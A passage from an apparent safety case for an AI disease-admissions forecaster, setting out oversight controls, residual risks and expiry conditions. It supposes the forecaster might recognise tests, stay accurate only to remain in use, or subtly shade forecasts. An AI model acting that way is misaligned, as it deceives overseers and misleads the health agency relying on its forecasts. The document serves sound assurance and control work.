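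- Controls: the agency's own staff check the permissions and the model's checksum every week, and an epidemiologist reviews any forecast that differs by more than 0.2 from a simple statistical model's.
- Defeaters answered: the forecaster might have recognised the test, but a copy that tried to pick out the test questions was right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The log covers only a mild winter, so the envelope excludes severe ones.
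- Defeaters accepted as residual risk: the forecaster might be accurate because accuracy keeps it in use. It might shade a single important forecast, or shade many by less than 0.01. The agency accepts the last of these because a shift that small would not change any of its decisions.
- Expiry: the claim lapses after 12 months. It lapses at once if anyone retrains the model, changes the prompt or scaffold, adds a tool, permission or memory, admits new users or publishes the forecasts. It also lapses if admissions leave the stated range or the auditor finds an answer that nobody can explain.

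If admissions in one region reach 700 in January, the expiry conditions end the claim in the week when the agency most wants a forecast. The agency would need a fallback ready, such as the simple statistical model, or would have to let its epidemiologist check every answer until the assessor had tested the forecaster on figures from a severe winter.
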